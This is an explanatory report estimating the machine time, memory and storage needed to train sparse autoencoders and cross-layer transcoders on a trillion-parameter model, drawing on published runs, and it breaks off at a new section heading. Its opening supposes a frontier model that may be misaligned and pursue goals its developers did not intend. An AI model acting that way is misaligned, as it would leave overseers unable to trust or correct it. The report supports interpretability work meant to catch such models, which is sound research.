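# How long it takes to apply interpretability tools to a frontier AI model

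## What has to be built before a model can be read

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. Training a large language model adjusts its parameters, a very large collection of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes down the rules the model follows, the people who trained it cannot say which steps lead it to a given answer. Interpretability researchers try to recover those steps from the parameters.

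The speed of this work matters most when a developer has come to distrust a model. Suppose a company finds evidence in its tests or logs that its newest model may be misaligned, meaning roughly that the model acts towards goals its developers did not intend. The company stops work on the model for some weeks to look inside it before deciding what to do. It has every parameter, can run the model on any text, and can record any number the model computes, but on the first day it may have no way to turn those numbers into something a person can read. The most widely studied tools for doing this are themselves neural networks, and the company has to train a set of them on that particular model.

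### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a passage, it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the usual design for language models. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, a matrix turns the list into a score for each possible next token.

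The list that travels up the stack is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the starting list and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers have no other way to pass information to one another. In large models, the stream can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token. An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer while processing one token, and all the tools below start from activations.

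Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens: it takes something from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writes it into the stream of the current one. This is how the stream at the word "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. In the simplest version it computes

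MLP(x) = g(x·A)·B

where x is the residual stream, A and B are matrices of learned parameters, and g is a simple non-linear function applied to each number in turn. The numbers that come out of g are the neurons. Matrix A determines what makes a neuron fire, and B determines what the neuron adds to the stream when it does. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

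### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A developer can't read a model just by listing what each neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to only one kind of input, such as French text or arithmetic, but many respond to several kinds with no visible connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

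The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one concept. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, but with some interference, where the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

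Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a small network that had only two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

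If real models do the same, each neuron carries a share of many features, and examining one neuron at a time won't separate them. Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition but gave up because such models can still learn neurons that respond to several features. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the measure of prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and trained a second network to separate its activations into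 features.

Two papers challenged the premise behind all this in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. The dispute is unresolved, but if the critics are right, a developer could skip much of the preparation described below.

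### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A dictionary is the set of features that a trained tool has learned. The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features. Its two steps, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, write them (with the symbols simplified), are

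f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here x is the activation and E is the encoder, a matrix that gives every feature in the dictionary a score. The function σ then sets almost all of the scores to zero, which gives f. Some designs keep only the K highest scores (TopK), while others drop any score below a threshold learned separately for each feature (JumpReLU). The decoder D holds one direction per feature, and multiplying D by f adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value in f. The rebuilt activation is x̂, and b and c are constant offsets. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

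Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature.

A small example uses an activation of only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by how far x extends along its direction, with the offsets at zero. The scores are 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. If the SAE keeps only the highest, decoding gives 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The squared error is 0.02, so with a penalty λ of 0.1 per active feature, the loss is 0.12. Keeping the other two features instead would rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 0.2. Training therefore favours the single feature and treats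 the scores of 3.1 and 3.9 as interference. With λ at 0.01, the pair has the lower loss, 0.02 against 0.03 for the single feature. The activation doesn't determine which λ is correct, so researchers choose it, and their choice determines how finely the dictionary divides up the model.

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model got from one set of features to the next, which a developer trying to explain a suspicious answer also wants to know. A transcoder comes closer to showing this. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so the reconstruction term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's true output. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, the path between features no longer passes through the MLP's non-linear step. If researchers also hold attention fixed, they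 can calculate the direct influence of one feature on a later one using only multiplication and addition.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum of contributions from all the layers up to it:

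ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·f(1) + D(2→ℓ)·f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·f(ℓ)

Separate dictionaries for each layer tend to learn the same concept repeatedly as it passes through the model, which makes it harder to trace what caused what. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the concept once, but it needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. For a model with 60 layers, that means 1,830 decoders, compared with 60 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues built ordinary transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3 they covered, up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest.

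### From activations to a tested explanation

The developer first runs the model over a large body of text and saves its activations as training data for the dictionaries, a step called harvesting. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model with openly available weights. An overnight run recorded one layer over 3 billion tokens and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. Once the software exists, machine time limits how fast a harvest can go. Programs that run large models quickly merge and split texts to use the chips efficiently, so Goodfire's engineers had to modify one to keep track of which activation belonged to which token. A developer can do that work long before it has any reason to pause a model.

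The next step is to train many dictionaries, which again takes mostly computing time. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP), as well as transcoders, in several sizes. People still have to decide which dictionaries are good enough to use. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number that would distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones, but did not find a satisfactory one.

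Each feature in a newly trained dictionary is just a direction without a label until someone looks at the passages where it fires and writes down what they have in common. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) uses other language models to write the labels and help score them. Labelling is therefore automated too, with people checking samples and settling doubtful cases.

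Once the features have labels, researchers can build attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output, for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path ran through features for the word's first letter to a feature that promotes "DAG". Attribution graphs also include error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary could not reconstruct. These nodes have an influence, but what they represent is unexplained.

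After a computer draws the graph, a person has to interpret it. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that this takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and suggested AI assistance as one way to shorten the work. Current models reason over thousands of words before they answer, so human time limits this stage far more than the earlier ones.

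The last stage checks the graph against the real model, because the graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the same answer by a different route. In an intervention test, researchers switch a feature off in the real model, or turn it up, and see whether the predicted effect follows. If the graph above is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should disturb the D in "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found that such tests generally produced the kinds of effects their graphs predicted, with some deviations. Each test needs little computing, so researchers spend the time deciding what to test and what would count as a failure.

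The developer does the harvesting, training and labelling once per model, and more chips make all three faster. It has to repeat the reading and testing for each behaviour it wants to explain.

### What frontier scale means in late 2026

The largest models in use have about a trillion parameters or more. Goodfire puts today's frontier models above a trillion, and Cammarata refers to models of up to trillions of parameters, with the open-weight Kimi K3 as his example. The size of the leading closed models is inferred, because their developers do not publish it. The developers also keep other design details private, which is why testingthewaters (2026), in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regretted that nobody outside can tell whether techniques shown on open models work on the laboratories' own. A developer knows these details of its own model, but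 anyone estimating from outside how long it would take to examine that model has to use an open one, such as Kimi K2, as a substitute.

Parameter count is also only a rough guide to the work involved. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP consists of many blocks and only a few of them run on any given token, so harvesting activations can take much less compute than the total size suggests. The compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the width of the residual stream, the number of layers and the number of features the researchers choose. Doubling a model's parameters may require much less than twice the dictionary training, or more than twice if the researchers decide that the larger model represents more concepts and needs a larger dictionary.

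## Calculating the machine time

A dictionary is a handful of very large matrices, and training puts every token through the same multiplications. This makes the arithmetic easy to count before anyone has rented a chip. It depends on four numbers:

- N, the number of features in the whole dictionary
- d, the width of the model, meaning how many numbers an activation holds
- L, the number of layers in the model
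- T, the number of tokens in the training text

### Counting the operations

An SAE or an ordinary transcoder has an encoder with N·d parameters and a decoder with the same number. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then goes back through the matrices to find out how each parameter should change to shrink the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because the chip does one round of multiplication to carry the error back through the matrix and another to work out the changes. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and with 2·N·d parameters:

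single-layer dictionary ≈ 12·N·d·T operations

The true figure is slightly lower because nothing comes before the encoder, so the chip can skip propagating the error back past it. The same formula works for a set of transcoders, one for each layer, if N is the total number of features across all layers.

Almost every feature is zero on any given token, so most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Chips normally do them anyway, because they multiply whole matrices much faster than they pick out scattered entries. The machine time therefore depends on how many features the dictionary has, and hardly at all on how many are active.

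A CLT feature costs more because it stores a separate direction of d numbers for each layer it can write to: L of them in the first layer, one in the last and about L/2 on average. Adding the d numbers of the encoder gives

cross-layer transcoder ≈ 6·N·d·(1 + L/2)·T operations

For a fixed total number of features, training compute rises roughly in proportion to the model's depth. In a model with 60 layers, a CLT feature takes about 15 times as much compute to train as an ordinary transcoder feature. If researchers instead fix the number of features per layer, N also grows with L, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the compute.

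Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs at equal training compute and found that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on the others. Each CLT feature takes more compute, but a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given quality.

The same researchers estimated the number of operations needed for CLTs on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and these estimates can be used to check the formula. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. For 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 2 million × 2,304 × 14 × 1 billion, or 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and the published estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁰. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. For 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the formula gives 7.1 × 10²¹, and the published estimate is 6.9 × 10²¹. The results agree to within 3%, mostly because Ameisen and colleagues counted operations in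 the same way. Their figures are also estimates, so this agreement doesn't show that a real run takes this many operations.

They also converted operations into time, assuming that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed. This gave 210 H100-hours for the smaller model and 3,844 for the larger. These figures imply 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ per H100-hour.

### A model with a trillion parameters

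This report uses Kimi K2 as an open stand-in for a frontier model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The totals below come from applying the two formulas to a model of that shape at 50% of peak speed, not from any laboratory's records.

The table covers an SAE on one layer, a set of ordinary transcoders and two sizes of CLT. The smaller CLT copies Ameisen and colleagues' largest, which had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Spread over 61 layers, 30 million features is only about 490,000 per layer. A billion features would give each layer about 16 million, as many as the SAE has for its single layer.

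| Dictionary | Features | Tokens | Parameters | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer | 16 million | 3 billion | 0.23 trillion | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2,300 |
| Transcoders, all layers | 30 million | 16 billion | 0.43 trillion | 4.1 × 10²² | 23,000 |
| CLT | 30 million | 16 billion | 6.8 trillion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 361,000 |
| CLT | 1 billion | 16 billion | 226 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 12 million |

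The SAE would take about a day and a half on 64 chips. The smaller CLT would take 15 days on 1,000 chips, and the larger 50 days on 10,000. SAEs of the same size on all 61 layers would take about 140,000 H100-hours, or six days on 1,000 chips, but they would not provide the links between layers that a CLT does.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and about 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active on any one token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The single SAE takes about 0.14% of that compute, the smaller CLT takes 22%, and the billion-feature CLT takes about seven times as much as pretraining.

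The formulas don't use total parameter count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters but the same 61 layers and the same width as Kimi K2, so every row of the table would be the same for it. Moonshot AI's model page for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and the same width of 7,168. The SAE would take as many H100-hours on Kimi K3 as on Kimi K2. The 30-million-feature CLT would take about 545,000 H100-hours, about 50% more than on Kimi K2, although Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters.

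### Memory runs out first

Dividing H100-hours by the number of chips gives the training time only if the dictionary fits in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two running averages with each parameter, which takes six bytes in total at 16 bits per number. The 30-million-feature CLT therefore needs 41 terabytes. Ameisen and colleagues set aside a fixed fraction of each chip's memory for parameters and leave the rest for intermediate results. If that fraction is half, fitting the dictionary in memory takes about 1,000 H100s.

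The billion-feature CLT needs about 34,000 H100s to hold one copy. Even if the parameters and their averages filled the chips' memory completely, leaving no room for computation, it would need 17,000. So although the operation count suggests 50 days on 10,000 H100s, that many chips can't hold the CLT. On 34,000 it would take 15 days, the same as the smaller CLT on 1,000, because once parameters fill their share of a chip's memory, the chip does the same amount of arithmetic per token however large the whole dictionary is. A developer with just enough chips to hold one copy will always wait about 15 days for 16 billion tokens.

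Finishing sooner takes more chips than that minimum, but the network limits how much they help. In the set-up Ameisen and colleagues describe, each chip holds some of the features and computes their contribution to the predicted MLP outputs. The chips then sum their contributions so that each one has the full prediction. For a CLT on Kimi K2, a full prediction is 61 × 7,168 numbers per token, or about 0.9 megabytes. In the standard way of summing across many chips, each chip sends about twice that amount. Processing 16 billion tokens in 15 days means processing about 12,300 a second, so each chip sends about 22 gigabytes a second and must also receive activations. Nvidia's own H100 servers give each chip a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. Spreading the dictionary over 2,000 chips would in theory halve the time, but each chip would then have to send 43 gigabytes a second, which leaves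 little spare capacity.

The developer could instead train two complete copies on different halves of the text and keep them synchronized, which would take 1,000 more chips for each copy. Ameisen and colleagues also outline a way to divide the decoder so that chips exchange only the active features. This would greatly reduce the traffic, but they had not built it.

Ordinary transcoders avoid most of this. They do the same arithmetic per chip as a CLT but need only 1/L of the network traffic, and a set with 30 million features fits on about 65 chips.

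Storage is the largest of these numbers and probably the least troublesome. Saving both the input and the output of every MLP over 16 billion tokens means

16 billion × 61 layers × 2 × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 28 petabytes

which would fill nearly a thousand 30-terabyte drives. The same arithmetic gives 43 terabytes for one layer over 3 billion tokens, which is in keeping with the 33 terabytes that Goodfire's harvest took up after compression. Reading 28 petabytes over 15 days works out at 22 gigabytes a second for the whole cluster, a load that a file system built for 1,000 chips ought to handle. A developer short of disk space could harvest some of the text, train on it, delete the activations and harvest more. It couldn't make the portions too small, though, because Ameisen and colleagues found that a dictionary learns significantly worse when the tokens are not well shuffled.

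Producing the activations takes far less computing than training on them. Running Kimi K2 forwards over 16 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ operations, or 570 H100-hours at the same efficiency. That is under 0.2% of the computing needed to train the smaller CLT, and it would still be under 2% if the run were ten times less efficient. Recording all 61 layers takes no more arithmetic than recording one, but it means moving 61 times as much data.

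### What the formula leaves out

The weakest number in the calculation is probably the 50% of peak speed. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a training run on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The CLT had 65,536 features per layer, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The formula gives 19 H100-hours, so the chips were doing useful work at about 7% of their peak speed.

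A large laboratory with engineers who specialise in this should do better than an academic group with a new library. But a CLT spread over a thousand chips has to move far more data between chips than one that fits in a single server, and the published estimates don't show that a run of that size reaches 50%. At the speed Draye and colleagues got, the 30-million-feature CLT for Kimi K2 would need about 2.5 million H100-hours instead of 361,000.

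The table assumes the same 16 billion training tokens for a dictionary of a billion features as for one of 30 million, which understates how much text the larger dictionary needs. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token. At that rate, 16 billion tokens would give each feature an average of about 53,000 examples to learn from in the smaller dictionary and about 1,600 in the larger one. Many features are much rarer than average and would get almost none.

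Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provide better evidence in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, released in 2023, and found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about N^0.65, where N is the dictionary size. Total compute then grows as N^1.65, because the compute per token is proportional to N. They point out that the token requirement must start growing faster at some size, because otherwise the number of tokens per feature would shrink towards zero.

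Their largest SAE had 16 million features and used 40 billion tokens. With that many tokens, the SAE in the table would take 31,000 H100-hours rather than 2,300. It isn't obvious how this finding applies to a CLT. If a billion-feature CLT behaves like 61 SAEs of 16 million features each, 40 billion tokens may be enough, and the machine time rises from 12 million to 30 million H100-hours. If the token requirement instead grows with the CLT's total number of features, starting from 16 billion tokens at 30 million features, the CLT needs about 156 billion tokens and 118 million H100-hours. Both CLT estimates still assume 50% of peak speed.

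Some of the features that a developer trains will also be useless. Features in large dictionaries tend to die, meaning that they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures, which they used to reduce this to 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE. The formula includes the full machine time for dead features, so a run with many of them could take several times more machine time per working feature than the table suggests.

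Tuning adds relatively little machine time if settings that work in small runs also work in large ones. Machine time is proportional to N × T, so a trial with a tenth of the features on a tenth of the tokens takes 1% as long as the full run, and ten such trials take 10%. Gao and colleagues chose their learning rates, the size of each training step, by testing small SAEs and extrapolating the trend. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar but called their rules for learning rate and training length "rough best-guess estimates". They also had to raise the sparsity penalty as their Haiku dictionaries grew, because otherwise too many features became active. A setting that works at small scale can therefore fail at full scale, and each failed full-size run adds its whole machine time to the total and delays a developer in a hurry by another 15 days.

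The formula also leaves out the time engineers need to write the code that shards the dictionary, moves the activations and restarts the run when a chip breaks. Draye and colleagues say that industry laboratories keep their CLT frameworks private, and that most open code lacks essential parts such as efficient sharding. A laboratory that already trains CLTs has this code, but one that starts on the day it becomes suspicious might spend the first weeks of the pause writing it, with its chips mostly idle.

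The size of the model under study is the hardest factor to account for. Its width and depth are easy to look up, and the formula handles both, but larger models also need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design and differed in size. With 32 active features per token throughout, the larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. N therefore has to rise with model size, which also raises T through the token requirement, but nobody has determined by how much for a model with trillions of parameters. The machine time for a dictionary of a given size is easy to calculate, but the size needed depends on how much of the model the dictionary must capture and has to be measured.

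### A laboratory's chips

Whether any of this is practical depends on how much computing power the organization doing it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the largest AI developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, with other chips converted according to how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with a 90% interval for Anthropic of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

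These estimates are based on power figures and spending. Anthropic's own statements suggest that the estimate for Anthropic is about right for that date but too low for now. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which alone are equivalent to about 650,000 H100s by the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic also expected nearly a gigawatt of Amazon capacity to come online by the end of 2026, and in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* it announced well over a gigawatt of Google's chips for the same year. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the Amazon and Google capacity would add roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents if it arrived on schedule.

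Even on the older figure of 1.2 million chips, 1% of the fleet (12,000 chips) would train the smaller CLT in about 30 hours at 50% of peak speed, or in nine days at the speed Draye and colleagues measured. The billion-feature CLT would not fit on 12,000 chips, but it would fit on 10% of the fleet. Those chips would train it on 16 billion tokens in about four days at 50% of peak speed, or on 40 billion tokens in 74 days at the measured speed.

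A laboratory could probably free up 10% of its chips if it wanted to. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research chips are easier to divert than chips that serve customers, and a company that has stopped work on its newest model presumably has some idle chips.

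The cost of the smaller CLT is trivial. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, the smaller CLT would cost $0.7 million on the optimistic assumptions and $5 million at the slower speed. The billion-feature CLT would cost from $23 million to over $400 million, and the upper figure is nearly 5% of everything Anthropic spent on compute in those six months. A company that feared its newest model was misaligned might well pay that, but it would find it harder to wait 74 days when it had planned to stop for a few weeks.

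## What published training runs took, and what shortens them

Published training runs offer a check on these calculations, especially on how fast the chips run in practice. Most developers report how many features they trained but not how long it took, so some of the times below are calculated from the speeds and sizes they report.

### Every layer of smaller models

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest published accounts. Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of its open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions at different sparsity levels. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI spent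 on training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is about 35,000 H100-hours at 50% of peak speed, or a day and a half on a thousand H100s.

The 50% figure is realistic for this kind of work. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which was 51% of their peak speed. SAEs of this size were trained on 8 billion tokens, which takes about 24 hours at that speed. Each SAE trains independently, so a developer with enough chips could train most of the 400 in the same 24 hours.

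Getting data to the chips fast enough was harder, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed means reading more than a gigabyte of activations a second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues therefore built servers that read each layer's activations once and passed them to all the SAEs training on that layer. The activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes), partly because each number was stored in 32 bits. Even so, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as producing them again. Lieberum and colleagues add that storage has less of an advantage for anyone who knows the right training settings in advance. A laboratory that had already tuned its settings on an earlier model might therefore be able to skip much of the storage.

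Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, and said that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and ordinary transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to 262,000 features per dictionary, or up to a million in four chosen layers of each model. They trained CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion models, with at most 512,000 features. For the three larger models, the only dictionaries that span layers each cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

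Even with previous experience and 110 petabytes of data, McDougall and colleagues stopped building full CLTs at models of a billion parameters. They attribute this to the memory and arithmetic required, which grow with the square of the number of layers if the number of features per layer stays the same. But they were making a free resource for outside researchers, and a company worried about its own model would presumably spend more.

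*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven open models with SAEs. The two largest are a 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. The SAEs read only the residual stream and are small, with 32,000 to 131,000 features each. Almost none of the features died. The SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 5 million features in total, a sixth as many as Anthropic's largest CLT.

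### Larger commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, but the ones below are presumably much larger than 27 billion parameters, except possibly Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature SAE on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. They split the SAE into 512 parts and found that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than their optimized one at the largest sizes. If GPT-4 were as wide as Kimi K2, training would take the 31,000 H100-hours calculated earlier for 40 billion tokens, or two and a half days on 512 H100s. They write that compute constraints kept them from training this SAE to convergence, although OpenAI surely had enough chips for a longer run. The constraint was probably the share of the company's chips that one interpretability team could get, and a company that has stopped work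 to examine a model can increase that share immediately.

Anthropic published SAEs with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, eight months after its work on a one-layer toy model (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). The team had to build most of the infrastructure for this training run along the way. They split the SAE across chips, enlarged the system that collects activations, wrote a shuffle that worked on much larger datasets, and made feature visualizations that could handle millions of features. The formula leaves out this kind of engineering time.

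According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest Sonnet SAE were alive, so the run wasted nearly two-thirds of its training compute on features that never fired. OpenAI's SAE was less than half the size but had more live features, about 15 million.

Of the training runs described here, only those for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku CLTs covered every layer of a commercial model. Anthropic trained a series of these CLTs, with 300,000 to 30 million features, on a mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data. It published compute estimates for Gemma 2 models but not for Haiku, so how long the largest run took is unknown. Haiku was the smallest Claude model on sale at the time.

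### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

The published runs on the largest models come from Goodfire, which worked on open models made by other companies. In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning data and the other on mathematical reasoning data to find the features that R1 uses when it works through hard problems.

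Goodfire then moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and described how it harvested the activations. Its engineers modified the open-source program SGLang.

Goodfire saved a lot of time by collecting texts beforehand and running the model on them, instead of having it generate any. A model has to generate tokens one after another but can process many tokens of existing text at once, and SAE training only needs the activations. This approach suits a developer with a suspect model, because the logs already hold millions of tokens that the model generated.

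Kimi K2 was also too big for one chip, so Goodfire spread it over eight, each of which holds only part of every layer's result. The chips combine their parts at certain points, and Goodfire recorded the residual stream at one of these, just after the MLP's contribution. Each chip has the complete activation at that point, so the engineers didn't have to write code to assemble it.

Goodfire's program first copies each activation to a spare area of the chip's own memory, which is quick, so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copy to ordinary memory, and another compresses it and writes it to disk. Copying activations directly to ordinary memory could easily have slowed everything down, because the chip would have had to wait for each copy to finish.

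With all this in place, one server with eight chips processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten servers processed 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The harvest used about 480 chip-hours. That is four or five times the ideal figure of about 110 H100-hours, based on the operation count in the previous section, but still very little compared with the training.

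The harvest covered one of the model's 61 layers. Goodfire trained an SAE on the harvested activations and used its features to change the model's reasoning during generation, but it did not publish the SAE's size or how long the training took. By the formula, a million features would need about 150 H100-hours, or two hours on the same 80 chips if they were H100s. Sixteen million features would take 29 hours on those chips. An outside company that already had the harvesting code could therefore probably build a working SAE for one layer of a trillion-parameter model within two or three days.

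These are the runs in order of model size, as far as the sizes are known:

| Run | Model | What it covers | Largest dictionary | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | three places in every layer | 1 million | 4–16 billion |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | three places in every layer, and transcoders | 1 million | – |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | residual stream at every layer | 131,000 | – |
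| Anthropic's CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | MLPs in every layer | 30 million | 16 billion |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | one layer | 34 million | – |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one layer | 16 million | 40 billion |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671B | two SAEs | – | – |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | one layer | – | 3 billion |

Published runs cover less of the model as models grow, from every layer to a single one. Rough arithmetic suggests that covering every layer of a frontier-scale model is still feasible. Suppose a developer trained SAEs for Kimi K2 like those Gemma Scope 2 offers for Gemma 3, with 262,000 features at three places in each layer, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. Training all 183 SAEs would take about 100 H100-hours each, or 18 hours in total on 1,000 chips. The activations would take up about 21 petabytes, and a file system that could write 200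 gigabytes a second would need 29 hours to store them, so collecting the activations would take longer than training the SAEs. SAEs of that size might be far too small for a model with a trillion parameters, but the lack of a public run like this probably has more to do with who has had a reason to pay for one than with whether it is feasible.

### Storing less

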